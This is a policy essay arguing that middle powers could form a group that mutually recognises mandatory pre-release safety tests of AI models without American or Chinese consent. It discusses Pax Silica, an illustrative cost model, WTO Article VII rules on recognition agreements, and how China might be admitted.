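States that can't wait for Washington and Beijing to agree could start without one or both of them. Pax Silica, an American initiative on technology supply chains, began without China. VOA lists Japan, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and Israel as the partners that signed its founding declaration in December 2025. Eleven months later, these five and the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration, which came out of the initiative, together with the UK, India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. Anews reported that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign a week later.

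The group has grown quickly, but its focus is protecting sensitive technology and critical infrastructure rather than AI safety. The signatories reaffirmed the importance of cooperating on "the enforcement of our respective policies", according to the text in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), so each country can keep its own rules. They propose five working groups. The one on security and resilience could take up safety tests, but the others deal with innovation policy, the use of AI in key sectors, supply chains and secure trading hubs. Members have a strong reason to join because the United States controls technology they need, so a safety group without the United States would have to offer them some other benefit.

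In a commentary summarized in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr propose that countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members open their markets only to models that have passed mandatory pre-release tests and independent audits. These countries would also share laboratories and a system for monitoring incidents, and prepare a common position for an AI summit in Geneva in June 2027.

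This plan gets around the deadlock because it doesn't need American or Chinese consent. The middle powers would impose a common requirement on foreign developers and would need to recognize only each other's tests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a full set of tests costs a developer $100 million and that each of ten states brings it $30 million in profit. If only one state demands the tests, the developer loses less by leaving that state. If all ten demand them and accept a single report, leaving would cost it $300 million, so it pays for the tests. But if each state insists on its own tests, the developer would have to spend $100 million in every market, so it leaves them all.

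In this example, four of the ten states are enough to get the model tested, because four markets are worth $120 million. A state that dropped out would still benefit from the tests the others required, which may tempt too many to leave. The states should therefore set a minimum number of members that must join before the requirement takes effect, as many treaties do.

The main danger is that the United States could retaliate with tariffs or by restricting access to its models, as it did for foreign users in June. Trump also announced on November 20 that the United States would penalize companies that try to build data centers abroad, according to KJZZ. If it does, middle powers will have fewer data centers to inspect and will depend more on services run from the United States. The plan would also do little about models that developers never release.

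A recognition group could draw some of its members from the states that endorse the Paris Declaration, which remains open to new endorsements, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). But a state can endorse the declaration without changing its law. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law and technology scholar at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that such commitments will never work without regulators to follow them up. A recognition group needs stricter entry conditions because its members will rely on each other's work.

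Two or three founding states could begin with one duty, such as outside tests of cyber capabilities, and publish the conditions for joining. A candidate would send observers, run its laboratory in parallel with the founders', and then gain recognition for that duty alone. States without a laboratory could join by accepting the others' reports. Members should decide on candidates by majority vote, judging them only on the published conditions. Otherwise one member could keep out a qualified state over an unrelated dispute, much as the EU withheld recognition from Swiss stock exchanges.

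WTO rules also favor opening recognition agreements to other states. Under Article VII of the services treaty, a state that joins a recognition agreement must give other interested WTO members an adequate opportunity to negotiate their entry or a comparable agreement. It must announce negotiations early enough for others to express interest before substantive talks begin, and it may not use recognition to discriminate between countries. The treaty on technical barriers to trade is weaker. It requires states to notify others of agreements that may significantly affect trade, but only encourages them to discuss admission with states that ask.

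A state with an opportunity to negotiate has no right to join, so a group could turn it down if its laboratory failed the parallel tests. It is also uncertain how far Article VII covers AI, because the article deals with licensing and certifying companies that supply services. An agreement to recognize a developer's license would fit better than one to recognize tests of a particular model. If Article VII did not apply, a group that waived tests only for its members' developers could violate the treaty's general ban on favoring some countries over others, unless an exception applied, such as the one for essential security.

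China has already objected to groups of this kind. Asked about the San Francisco Declaration, a foreign ministry spokesperson said China opposed "closed, exclusive groupings" in AI, according to VOA. A group that admitted states because they were American allies would have no good reply. A group with published technical conditions could invite China to apply for recognition of a single duty, such as testing for biological capabilities, and judge its laboratory by the same parallel tests as any other. If China refused to let foreign observers in, the members might have to exclude it, but they could name the condition it had not met.
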